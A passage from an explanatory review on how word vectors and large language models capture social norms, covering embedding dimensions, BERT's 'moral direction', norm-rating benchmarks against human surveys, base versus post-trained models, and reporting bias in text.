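Subtracting the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" removes the contexts that the two words share. In the small invented table of the previous section, "whisper" and "shout" had the same values for "voice", "heard" and "name". Subtracting "shout" from "whisper" leaves 4.3 for "church", −3 for "crowd" and 0 for everything else, so the line from "shout" to "whisper" runs from crowds to churches. "Candle" has a cosine of 0.82 with this line, which puts it far toward the "whisper" end, because candles and whispers both turn up in churches.

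Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used this method to study class, gender and race. A single pair of opposites is noisy, so they averaged several. For class, the pairs included rich and poor, affluence and poverty, and richest and poorest:

class dimension = mean of (first word's vector − second word's vector) over all pairs

A word's class association is the cosine similarity between its vector and this average. On a similar gender dimension, "hockey" and "boxing" fall on the masculine side, "softball" and "tennis" on the feminine side, and "soccer" close to the middle.

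As a check on these positions, 398 Americans rated 59 items, such as steak, jazz and various first names, from 0 to 100 on each dimension. For vectors trained on Google News, the correlation with the average ratings was 0.88 for gender and 0.70 for race. Across four embeddings, the correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.90 for gender, from 0.40 to 0.60 for class, and from 0.17 to 0.70 for race. The 0.17 came from a collection of books that included many technical works, in which race may rarely come up. The method also did badly where people saw little difference between items. For clothing, the vectors put pairs in the right order by race only 51.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

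The line reflects shared beliefs even when they are historically wrong. Black musicians in Detroit helped invent techno in the 1980s, but both the vectors and the survey participants placed it towards the white end. Applying the method to books from different decades can also show when a belief became common. Arseniev-Koehler reports that Kozlowski and colleagues found that education became associated with social class in its own right only in recent decades. Earlier in the twentieth century, the two were linked through their association with cultivation.

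Each of these dimensions accounts for only a small share of the variation among all word vectors. In the Google News embedding, gender accounts for 0.57% and class for 0.47%. Researchers find these dimensions because they already know which opposite words to subtract from each other.

### A moral direction

The work that comes closest to norms began with the Moral Choice Machine, which Jentzsch and colleagues introduced in 2019. It uses sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. To score "murder", the program puts the word into a question, such as "Is it okay to murder?", and compares the question with two answers:

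score = cosine(question, "Yes, it is") − cosine(question, "No, it is not")

It then averages the score over ten such questions, including "Should I …?" and "Is it polite to …?". *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) compared sentence embeddings from Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and BERT, an early transformer, on 100 verbs. The scores correlated with the verbs' scores on the association test at 0.73 for the Google encoder and 0.88 for BERT.

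Those correlations are with association scores from a static embedding, not with human moral judgements. The scores measured how much closer a verb was to words such as "vacation" and "diamond" than to words such as "vomit" and "jail". Schramowski and colleagues also used these scores to choose the verbs, taking the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative, and choosing only extremes raises a correlation. The positive list includes "brunch", "picnic" and "sightsee". The negative list includes "murder" and "torture", but also "rot", "miscount" and "exculpate". Exculpating someone means clearing them of blame, which is not wrong, and Schramowski and colleagues explain that the word appears because of its connection with wrongdoing.

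They also tried a method that needs no answers. They put several dozen verbs, from "smile" to "torture", into the questions and averaged the resulting vectors for each verb. They then used principal component analysis, a relative of the singular value decomposition behind LSA, to find the direction along which the verbs differed most, which they called the moral direction. A phrase's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, so the method can rate phrases such as "kill people" and "kill time" as well as single verbs.

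It gets that pair right, which a count of the word "kill" could not do. Other results are odd. "Kill time" scored better than "help old people", and "be moral" was only slightly positive. Travelling to the United States was rated acceptable but travelling to Germany was not, which Schramowski and colleagues tentatively attribute to the historical content in Wikipedia. Under the older question-and-answer method, the Google encoder gave "eat meat", "pursue the truth" and "kill people" almost identical scores of −0.049, −0.048 and −0.047.

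A follow-up paper, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), added human judgments. In one study, 29 students answered yes or no to 117 questions about single verbs and about verbs in context. Context changed their answers significantly, so a verb alone does not determine whether an action is acceptable. BERT's score for each action correlated strongly with the share of people who said yes, both among the students and among a separate group of crowdworkers.

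The correlation shows that a model's vectors contain a rough ordering of actions from bad to good. But the questions run from killing to loving, and any measure of pleasantness would rank most of them correctly. Everyday norms require smaller distinctions, often between two harmless acts in the same place. The direction also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among the chosen verbs. The choice of verbs helped to produce that direction, because the largest difference within a set of kind and cruel actions will probably have something to do with kindness and cruelty.

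BERT scored having a gun as bad in every context tried, including self-defence. Crowdworkers' views varied by comparison, though the students' views tended to match its scores. BERT also scored "marry my girlfriend" slightly differently from "marry my boyfriend", which suggests that the direction picks up associations with gender as well as morality.

Word vectors seem not to separate different kinds of approval clearly. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes work by Kurdi and colleagues on 20 social groups, including professionals, Muslims and the unemployed. According to a prominent theory of stereotypes, groups seen as friendly should not also tend to be seen as competent. In both the vectors and IATs, however, groups associated with friendliness also tended to be associated with competence. If the vectors combine friendliness and competence into general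 favourability, they could combine rightness and pleasantness too, which could explain why "have fun" scored higher than "help old people" with BERT.

Schramowski and colleagues claim that norms leave a trace in a model's vectors. They say explicitly that they are not trying to show that the model "understands" morality.

### Why word counts produce lines and circles

Counts of neighbouring words can yield a line from feminine to masculine. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved how such orderly structure arises in simpler cases, starting with the months of the year. Language models and static embeddings both represent the months as points on a circle.

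The explanation begins with a regularity in text. How often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the gap between them. January goes with February about as strongly as June goes with July, and either pair goes together more strongly than two months half a year apart. In a 12-by-12 table of these values, each row is therefore the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always waves. If the values fall steadily with the gap, the strongest wave rises and falls once a year, and it comes in two versions a quarter of a year apart. With the months numbered m = 1 to 12, each month's values on these two waves are proportional to

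cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m)

which are the coordinates of twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Compression keeps the strongest patterns, so it keeps the circle.

Karkada and colleagues also derived how strong the faster waves should be. They measured position on a scale where the whole year has length 2, and let co-occurrence fall off as e^(−distance/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. With many evenly spaced points, the wave with n cycles a year then has an amplitude proportional to

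√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first. Because historical years don't wrap around, they form a rippled curve instead of a circle. Places vary in two directions, so a simple formula can recover latitude and longitude from their vectors. In each case, words co-occur less often when the times or places they name are farther apart, and their vectors form a matching shape.

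In vectors of moderate length, the circle of months survived after every sentence that mentions two months was removed, so it does not depend on those sentences there. The season affects many other words, such as "snow" and "beach", and each carries some information about where a month belongs. Karkada and colleagues call the season a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many counts at once.

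This research covered time and geography rather than manners, but the formality of an occasion may work the same way. It affects what people wear, how loudly they talk, what they eat and how they address one another. If words for similarly formal occasions share these contexts, compression should arrange the occasions roughly in order of formality, even if no writer ever compared a funeral with a job interview. This would help explain how a model could judge how inappropriate it is to belch in a chapel without having read about it.

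The months also show that this kind of structure leaves out direction. The counts depend only on the size of the gap between two months, so a circle that runs backwards fits them equally well. They place February between January and March but do not show which of those two comes first. A line through words has the same problem, so a researcher has to decide which end to call good. In the 2019 BERT study, the kind actions happened to get negative numbers.

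### What simple vectors can already do

Researchers often train a simple formula, called a probe or decoder, to predict a property from the numbers inside a language model. If it succeeds on new examples, they may conclude that the model represents the property. The moral direction is evidence of this type. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) introduced a control that repeats the analysis with static word vectors, averaged over the words in a name or text. Averaging discards word order, so whatever the decoder recovers was available from word associations alone.

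The first comparison used data from Gurnee and Tegmark, who had decoded the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the language model Llama-2. R² is the share of variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Static vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for latitude and longitude, and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. Llama-2 reached 0.88 to 0.91 for latitude and longitude, and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

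Barenholtz found that most of this advantage came from sorting places into the right country and people into the right century, which Llama-2 did much better. Within a century, no model could put people in a meaningful order by year of death. Within countries, a small version of Llama-2 ordered places by latitude with a correlation of only 0.35, though this was still higher than GloVe's 0.06. Some of the apparent geographic information comes from vocabulary. For instance, names of places farther east have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising".

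Part of the gap also arose because averaging the vectors for the words in a name doesn't identify the person or place. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. The small Llama-2 scored 0.82 for year of death on the same people, which was not a statistically distinguishable difference.

The emotion test is closer to social understanding. Earlier work had decoded characters' emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it processed stories that never named the emotion. Barenholtz used similar stories covering twelve emotions, written by another model that was also forbidden to name the emotion. The measure was AUC, the probability that a story with a given emotion gets a higher score for that emotion than a story with a different one, so chance is 0.5. Static vectors reached 0.84 to 0.88. They picked the right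 emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still mention an arrest, a lost job or a departed wife, which tend to appear near that word in other text.

Language models still did better on several of the tests, and Barenholtz does not claim that they lack internal models of the world. The largest transformer in the direct comparison had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have. The control challenges only the inference that a language model has an internal model of the world because information about the world can be decoded from it. It does not address experiments in which researchers alter a model's internal state and watch its behaviour change.

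If a decoder recovers the wrongness of actions from a language model, the model may represent wrongness, or the phrases may contain words that often appear near negative ones. For single verbs, the evidence already leans towards the second explanation, because static association scores account for 77% of the variation in BERT's moral scores (the square of the 0.88 correlation), although the selection of extreme verbs inflates this figure. The phrase "kill time" shows that BERT also uses context. To find out how much context adds, researchers would need phrases whose words suggest the wrong moral judgment, such as "laugh with old friends during the burial", which breaks a norm although nearly every word is pleasant, or "tell a patient that she has cancer", which a doctor ought to do although "cancer" is a grim word.

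### Which links are rules

Text about funerals in Britain or America often mentions black clothes, tears, lilies and rain. All four could have the same association score with "funeral", even though they relate to it in different ways. Many mourners wear black because they think others expect it. They cry because they are sad, and nobody blames a mourner who doesn't. Lilies are a custom that a family can ignore. Rain is weather, and is perhaps more common at funerals in novels than in life. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm separates the black clothes from the rest by what people expect of one another and whether they would still conform without those expectations, neither of which an association score measures.

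## How well language models predict everyday norms

Chatbots can answer direct questions about how people judge a behaviour, whereas word vectors yield only associations. Strimling and colleagues asked four models such questions and compared the answers with the ratings of ordinary Americans.

### 555 scenes

The scenes pair each of 37 behaviours with each of 15 situations. The behaviours include arguing, belching, flirting, praying audibly and doing a jigsaw puzzle, and the situations include a job interview, an elevator, a family dinner and one's own room. Some of the resulting scenes are familiar, such as shouting at a football game. Hardly anybody writes about others, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, so a model can't judge every scene by recalling advice about it.

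In January 2023, 555 Americans, balanced for gender, age, education and politics, each rated 50 of the scenes from 0 to 9. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scene. The average rating for a scene has a typical standard error of 0.32, so even a perfect model's predictions would differ slightly from the measured averages.

The researchers asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scene on the same scale, and to estimate their average rating to two decimals, without comment. They also explained in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not writing on its surface. They collected five answers per scene from each model and averaged them. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025.

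The researchers scored each model by averaging the distance between its estimate and the norm consensus across all scenes. They scored each person the same way, using that person's ratings. People had to answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the models' estimates and scored them again.

| Model | People beaten, two decimals | People beaten, whole numbers | Average error, two decimals | Average error, whole numbers |
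|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-4.5 predicted everyday norms better than all 555 people with its two-decimal estimates, and better than 553 of them with whole numbers. The paper's abstract reports the two-decimal percentage for GPT-4.5 but whole-number percentages for the other three models, which makes GPT-4.5's lead look larger than it was.

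The models' estimates also tracked the consensus closely from scene to scene, with an R² of 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.89 for GPT-4.5 and 0.91 for GPT-5. GPT-5 placed the scenes more accurately relative to one another than GPT-4.5 did, but its average error was larger. This is possible because R² here is a squared correlation, which ignores any constant shift. A model that rated every scene exactly one point too high would have an R² of 1 and an average error of 1. Claude Sonnet 4 often repeated a few values, such as 2.35, 6.75 and 8.75, which probably made its estimates less precise.

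### What the models got wrong

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenes on which GPT-4.5 did worst and looked up the other models' errors on them. The table shows six of these scenes. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scene | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
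| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | +2.44 | +2.51 | −3.69 | +3.06 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

The researchers suggest that the models interpreted "reading in church" as being absorbed in a book during the service, while people thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. They infer that understanding such a phrase may require experience of what people do in that setting. But GPT-5, which had no more experience of church services than GPT-4.5, rated reading in church at about 8, which is too high. All three later models came within about a point of the consensus on waving to a friend in one's own room, where GPT-4.5 made its largest error. An error that another language model avoids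 can't mark a limit on what a model can learn without living among people.

Some improvement on this list was to be expected, because the researchers chose scenes on which GPT-4.5 did badly. The list also leaves out the other models' worst mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, rated reading in class at about 2 out of 9, a bigger error than any GPT-4.5 made.

The errors about the movies are more likely to reflect a real limit, because all four models made them. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films romanticise kissing in a cinema and leave out the people sitting behind the couple. They also suggest that the word "mumbling" usually implies something bad, though in a cinema it may be the most considerate way to talk. They offer these explanations as speculation. Nobody has tested, for instance, whether the models would do better on "speak very quietly at the movies".

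Across all 555 scenes, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. Strimling and colleagues think this may show that parts of social understanding need more than patterns in text. But some of the correlation comes from sampling error in the survey, which is part of every model's error, though this alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The companies also train their models on much of the same web text and then refine them with similar methods, so the models could easily share a gap that better text would fill.

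### Why beating every individual is easier than it sounds

In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2025) was all the more impressed by the result because he thought the test favoured people, since the right answers were people's own average answers. But this gives an advantage only to people as a group, not to any individual.

People gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the average rating. Suppose a woman knows that Americans would on average rate reading in church about 6.5, but she sees nothing wrong with it and rates it 9. Her answer counts as an error of 2.5 points, even though she knows the norm.

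A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A standard error of 0.32 with 40 raters implies that individual ratings of a typical scene have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2. If the ratings are normally distributed, a person's average distance from the mean is

2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.6

If people differed from the consensus only by random scatter, the scatter would partly average out over 50 scenes, and most people's average errors would fall between 1.3 and 1.9. The best of 555 such people would score about 1.1, so all four models, with errors well below that, would beat every one of them. Real people varied more. About eleven participants had lower average errors than Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.87, so a few people stayed much closer to the consensus than random scatter would produce.

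Under the same assumptions, the average of k people's ratings misses the consensus by about 1.6/√k. GPT-4.5, whose error of 0.68 was smaller than that of any of the 555 people, is therefore about as accurate as the average of five or six of them. Claude Sonnet 4 is about as accurate as the average of three or four.

Strimling and colleagues anticipated the objection. They argue that someone who rates how appropriate a behaviour is mainly reports what she takes the shared standard to be, so her rating, like the model's, is an estimate of the norm. This is partly right, since a person who calls belching at a job interview inappropriate isn't merely describing her tastes. But people who know the norm can still give different ratings. One person avoids the ends of the scale, another imagines someone reading a thriller rather than a hymn book, and a third thinks the rule is silly. In Bicchieri's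 terms, the survey recorded what people themselves think one should do, while the prompt asked the models about people's opinions in general.

The fairest comparison gives people the same task as the models. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to estimate the average American rating of the same scenes, and compared them with six language models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. Many people gave extreme, right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about a population average. The difference between the tasks therefore does not fully explain the models' advantage. This conclusion is more modest, however, because outperforming the average person is a much weaker result than outperforming everyone.

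Averaging the people's estimates made them much more accurate, because different people made different mistakes. It helped little with the models' estimates, because the models erred in similar ways. Combining the people's estimates with the models' gave the most accurate results, which means that the people knew things about the norms that the models' estimates did not reflect.

### When a model should win

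Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, worked out the general conditions under which a model estimates a group's opinion better than people do. If k people or models each make an estimate and someone averages the results, the expected squared error is

bias² + ρV + (1 − ρ)V / k

Bias is the error the estimates share, V is the variance of a single estimate around its own average, and ρ is the correlation between different estimators' errors once the bias is removed. Asking more people shrinks only the last term.

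If a randomly chosen person gives her own opinion, her rating has no bias, because the correct rating is defined as the group's average. The variance of her rating is the variance of opinion in the group, which is 4 if the standard deviation is 2, as in the calculation above. A model will have a lower expected squared error than a single rating if its squared bias and variance add up to less than 4. Even a model that was wrong by 1.9 points on every scene would meet this condition, because its squared error would be 3.61.

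Amin and colleagues tested the analysis on 120 online comments. At least 50 women, 50 men and 50 non-binary people had said whether they found each comment toxic, and other people and a range of models estimated the percentage of each group that did. A single estimate from one of the GPT models was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. It was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings, which is close to the rough figure for everyday norms. Amin and colleagues attribute this accuracy to statistical properties, including low variance, and say it does not come from lived experience.

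Asking a model to reason before it answered often made its estimates worse. For example, Qwen3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find a comment calling men trash toxic, reasoning that they are not men and so were not the target. In fact, 89% did. Amin and colleagues found that models tended to switch from predicting how people would react to judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. The 320 Americans who gave right-or-wrong answers may have made a similar switch.

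The models also did less well when tested on differences between groups. For each comment, Amin and colleagues compared the estimated gap between men's and non-binary people's reactions with the real gap. Estimates by people from the relevant groups correlated with the real gaps at 0.31, but those of several models correlated at less than 0.08. The best models did about as well as people at estimating the gap between women and men. Estimates for each group can be accurate even if they reflect only what people in general find toxic and not what sets that group apart. This is a serious concern for norms, which by definition belong to particular populations.

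### Ninety societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested whether models can predict how norms differ around the world. Their benchmark was the survey behind *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, in which participants from 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers named each society and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate its average rating for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

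Within a given society, the models' estimates correlated strongly with the survey averages across the 150 scenes (0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model). When the researchers compared societies on one scene at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in the data.

The two results are compatible because societies agree about a great deal. People nearly everywhere will find talking at a party more acceptable than shouting in anger at a restaurant. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), a report on the survey, describes this agreement as a common moral compass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worldwide average varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 1, and that each society departs from this profile with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model that knew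 only the worldwide profile, and gave the same 150 answers for Japan, Nigeria and Brazil, would reach an average correlation within societies of about

1 / √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89

This is as high as the real models scored. A high correlation within a society is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything specific to that society. Likewise, because the American survey covered only one country, its results can't show whether GPT-4.5 had learned American manners specifically or mostly what people everywhere think.

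The models also underestimated how much societies differ. For the typical scene, their estimates varied across societies 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did, or 47% to 54% after a correction for sampling noise. Within a society, their estimates varied more from scene to scene than people's answers did, so the models did not understate differences in general.

Some of this flattening is sensible, and the weak correlation is the more serious failing. Someone who knows little about how two countries differ should guess that they are similar. If a forecaster's estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, the squared error is lowest when the estimates vary 30% as much as the truth does. By this standard, the models' estimates varied too much given how weakly they correlated with the survey. Exaggerating the differences between countries would make the estimates look more like the survey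 without making them more accurate.

Prompting language models in the language of the local survey can make their answers vary more between societies without matching the real differences better. In 16 societies, it raised the average correlation with survey answers by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation. But when researchers prompted the models about four societies in each of the four local languages, the additional variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a clean test because people there had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

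Performance depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading the newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models generally did better on behaviours that survey participants tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours.

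The differences that the language models missed are probably not random. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) explained 76% of the variation in norms across 42 societies in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, using a simple model based on how much moral concern a behaviour evokes, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. However, the 19 behaviours they studied were morally contentious, so the model may not apply to behaviours such as reading a newspaper.

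When no society was named, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three cases and for Australia in the fourth. But those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that research on moral values found a similar bias, with models making large errors about non-Western populations.

The models also predicted change over time poorly. For 26 societies and 120 scenes, the researchers could compare the survey with one from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models for estimates at both dates. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of the scenes, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%. GPT-5's modest success depended on scenes about listening to music on headphones. Without them, its estimated changes were unrelated to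 the real ones.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the local consensus than 82% of respondents were. The figure was 58% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. Each model's figure ranged from below 20% in some societies to above 90% in others. As the averaging argument shows, an estimator of the mean has a large advantage over people who give their own opinions. Despite this advantage, GPT-5.4 was further from the consensus than most respondents in the average society, partly because it rated behaviours as 0.64 points less acceptable than people did.

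The survey's samples were on average 70% students, and none was nationally representative. But this probably doesn't explain the poor results. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its answers with the students' own ratings, the correlation across societies rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The samples also reproduced differences that representative surveys had found in belief in God and other values, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.85.

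These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and better ones now exist, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, which Eriksson and colleagues used to help review the manuscript. Newer models may well predict cultural differences better, but the evidence so far doesn't show steady progress. GPT-5 had larger errors than GPT-4.5 on the American scenes, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5 on the international ones. The second comparison is confounded because GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not. Models from the same period also differ. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), which covers reactions to norm-breaking, closed models other than Claude rated situations much as people did, while open ones overestimated both wrongness and appropriateness.

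### Did the models learn this from text?

The comparison with 555 people can't show how much the models learned from text and how much they learned from post-training or images. A photograph of a congregation holding hymn books, for instance, is evidence about whether reading in church is appropriate.

The large errors are evidence against memorisation of the survey, which was also possible because the American ratings had been public since 2023. A model that had memorised the published averages would not have missed the rating for reading in church by nearly four points.

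The natural way to isolate the contribution of text is to compare a finished model with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no post-training. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, using 12,383 multiple-choice questions from American school exercises. The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B performed 38.6% better than its base model, an improvement they attribute to human feedback. But they defined social norms very broadly, including history, geography and telling facts from opinions. Post-training also teaches a model to answer questions in the format requested, so a base model may have the relevant knowledge and still fail to pick an option.

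Later studies avoided this problem by examining the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments involving 208,021 people and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training on instructions and 0.14 for training on reasoning, but they grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. Models with added training on images also did slightly worse than their base models, by 0.07 standard deviations. This does not support the idea that images make models good at predicting people, although the experiments covered behaviour in general and not manners.

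Predicting what people do also differs from predicting what they approve of, and post-training may affect the two differently. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted people's choices in strategic games. In multi-round games, where people bargain, bluff and retaliate, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the post-trained model predicted better about four times as often as the base model. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions towards what people approve of and away from what they do.

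If they are right, post-training should help models predict appropriateness ratings, which are about endorsement, and much of GPT-4.5's accuracy might come from human feedback. But their argument uses "normative" both for what human raters approve of and for what game theory recommends. These can differ. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, game theory recommends defecting, which people generally don't approve of. The post-trained models' success in single-round games was associated with predictions closer to game theory's, so it is weak evidence about approval.

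The toxicity experiment is closer to norms because it concerned how a group judges something. For the female group, Amin and colleagues compared several base models with their post-trained versions. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B was off by less than 1 percentage point on average, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out. After post-training, the average error was nearly 10 points, which could reflect training to be cautious about offensive language, but the variance of the answers fell by a factor of 33. A model from the French company Mistral showed the same pattern. The reduction in variance outweighed the added bias, so single estimates from the post-trained models were still more accurate than those from the base models.

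This suggests that the models had already learned roughly how much offence people take from predicting text, and that post-training made their answers more consistent but shifted them in one direction. Something similar could have happened with everyday norms. All four models in the study of 90 societies rated behaviours as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points, which may be the same kind of cautious bias. And because low variance lets an estimator beat individuals so easily, post-training could have helped GPT-4.5 outperform 555 people without teaching it anything new about manners.

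None of these comparisons used the 555 scenes. A direct test would give the scenes to a base model trained only on text, record the probability it assigns to each rating from 0 to 9, and calculate the average rating from those probabilities. Researchers could run this test on an open model, such as one of the Olmo models that Binz and colleagues used, but not on GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has never released its base version.

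## What people leave unsaid in text

One objection to learning norms from text is that the more secure a norm is, the less reason people have to mention it. For example, when a bus has only one passenger, the next person to board doesn't sit beside her. Hardly anyone writes this rule down, because readers already know it. A corpus might therefore contain plenty about norms that people argue over, such as whom to invite to a wedding, and very little about those that everyone follows.

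The objection assumes that people leave out what everyone knows, and that these omissions can't be inferred from what people do write. There is strong evidence for the first assumption, but it is much less clear whether the second is true.

### Lodgers in their own homes

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel thought that everyday life depends on background expectations that people see without noticing. When asked about these expectations, people can say little or nothing. *Studies of the Routine Grounds of Everyday Activities* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes how he made the expectations visible by having his students violate them, in what sociologists now call breaching experiments.

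For one exercise, he told 49 students to spend between 15 minutes and an hour at home behaving like lodgers. They had to be polite, avoid personal remarks, address their families formally and speak only when spoken to. Five students refused, one because her mother had a weak heart, and four attempts failed. In two of these, the family insisted on treating it as a joke, and in another, the parents decided that their daughter was being nice because she wanted something.

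The other 40 families were bewildered, and many became angry. They asked whether the student was ill, or blamed overwork or a quarrel with a fiancée. One student asked his mother, in front of her friends, if she minded him having a snack from the refrigerator. She was furious because he had been helping himself for years.

These students followed the rules for lodgers correctly, and their politeness caused offence. Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World* lists among the lessons of breaching that people take different things for granted in different situations. An etiquette book might well tell a guest to ask before opening the refrigerator, but it is unlikely to tell a son that he shouldn't ask.

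Garfinkel called the exercises demonstrations, not experiments, and meant them as an aid to a sluggish imagination. He had no comparison group, the students wrote the reports themselves, and some parents may just have been worried about a child who was suddenly acting differently. People can also notice a rule without breaking it. Another 33 students looked at their homes as a lodger would, without acting the part, and noticed how people handled cutlery and opened doors, as well as the bad table manners and bickering. Foreigners and newcomers see a place in much the same way, and some of them write about it.

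### Murder and breathing

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

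Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why people leave things out of text. First, people follow the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they don't mention that a man has two legs. Second, people write about what interests them, so they leave out even unusual facts if they are trivial. A report on a forest fire will cover the houses destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this could be why models are more accurate about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour than in reading a newspaper.

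Early language models reproduced reporting bias and sometimes made it worse. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, used American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared these frequencies with the scores three models gave the corresponding verbs. The mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 is a perfect match), was 2.94 for raw phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models gave better estimates than the counts for some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying; BERT ranked "killed" as the most likely verb to complete "The person is".

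This test is harsh on the models, because it treats their predictions of the next word as estimates of how often something happens. A model that gives "killed" a high probability may be predicting text correctly, since people write more about those who get killed. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that such scores are not frequencies, though researchers often use them to judge what is plausible.

Later tests were more encouraging, at least about colour. People are likelier to mention a blue pencil than a yellow one, so a model that only counted nearby words would get typical colours wrong. Shwartz and Choi had taken the correct colours from Wikipedia, which *The World of an Octopus* (2021) criticised because Wikipedia has the same bias, and that study collected typical colours from people instead. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*,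 then asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from language alone. (The octopus in both titles comes from a thought experiment about a creature that overhears language but never sees the world.)

Events seem to be harder. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models were better at telling impossible events from possible ones than likely events from unlikely ones. Text almost never describes impossible events, but it describes unlikely ones out of proportion to how often they happen. Breaches of a norm are possible and make good stories, so text over-represents them too. The paper notes that reporting bias also affects people. Blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the poor information in what sighted people say about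 those colours.

### Silence, scandal and fiction

Text can misrepresent social life in at least three ways, which do different kinds of damage.

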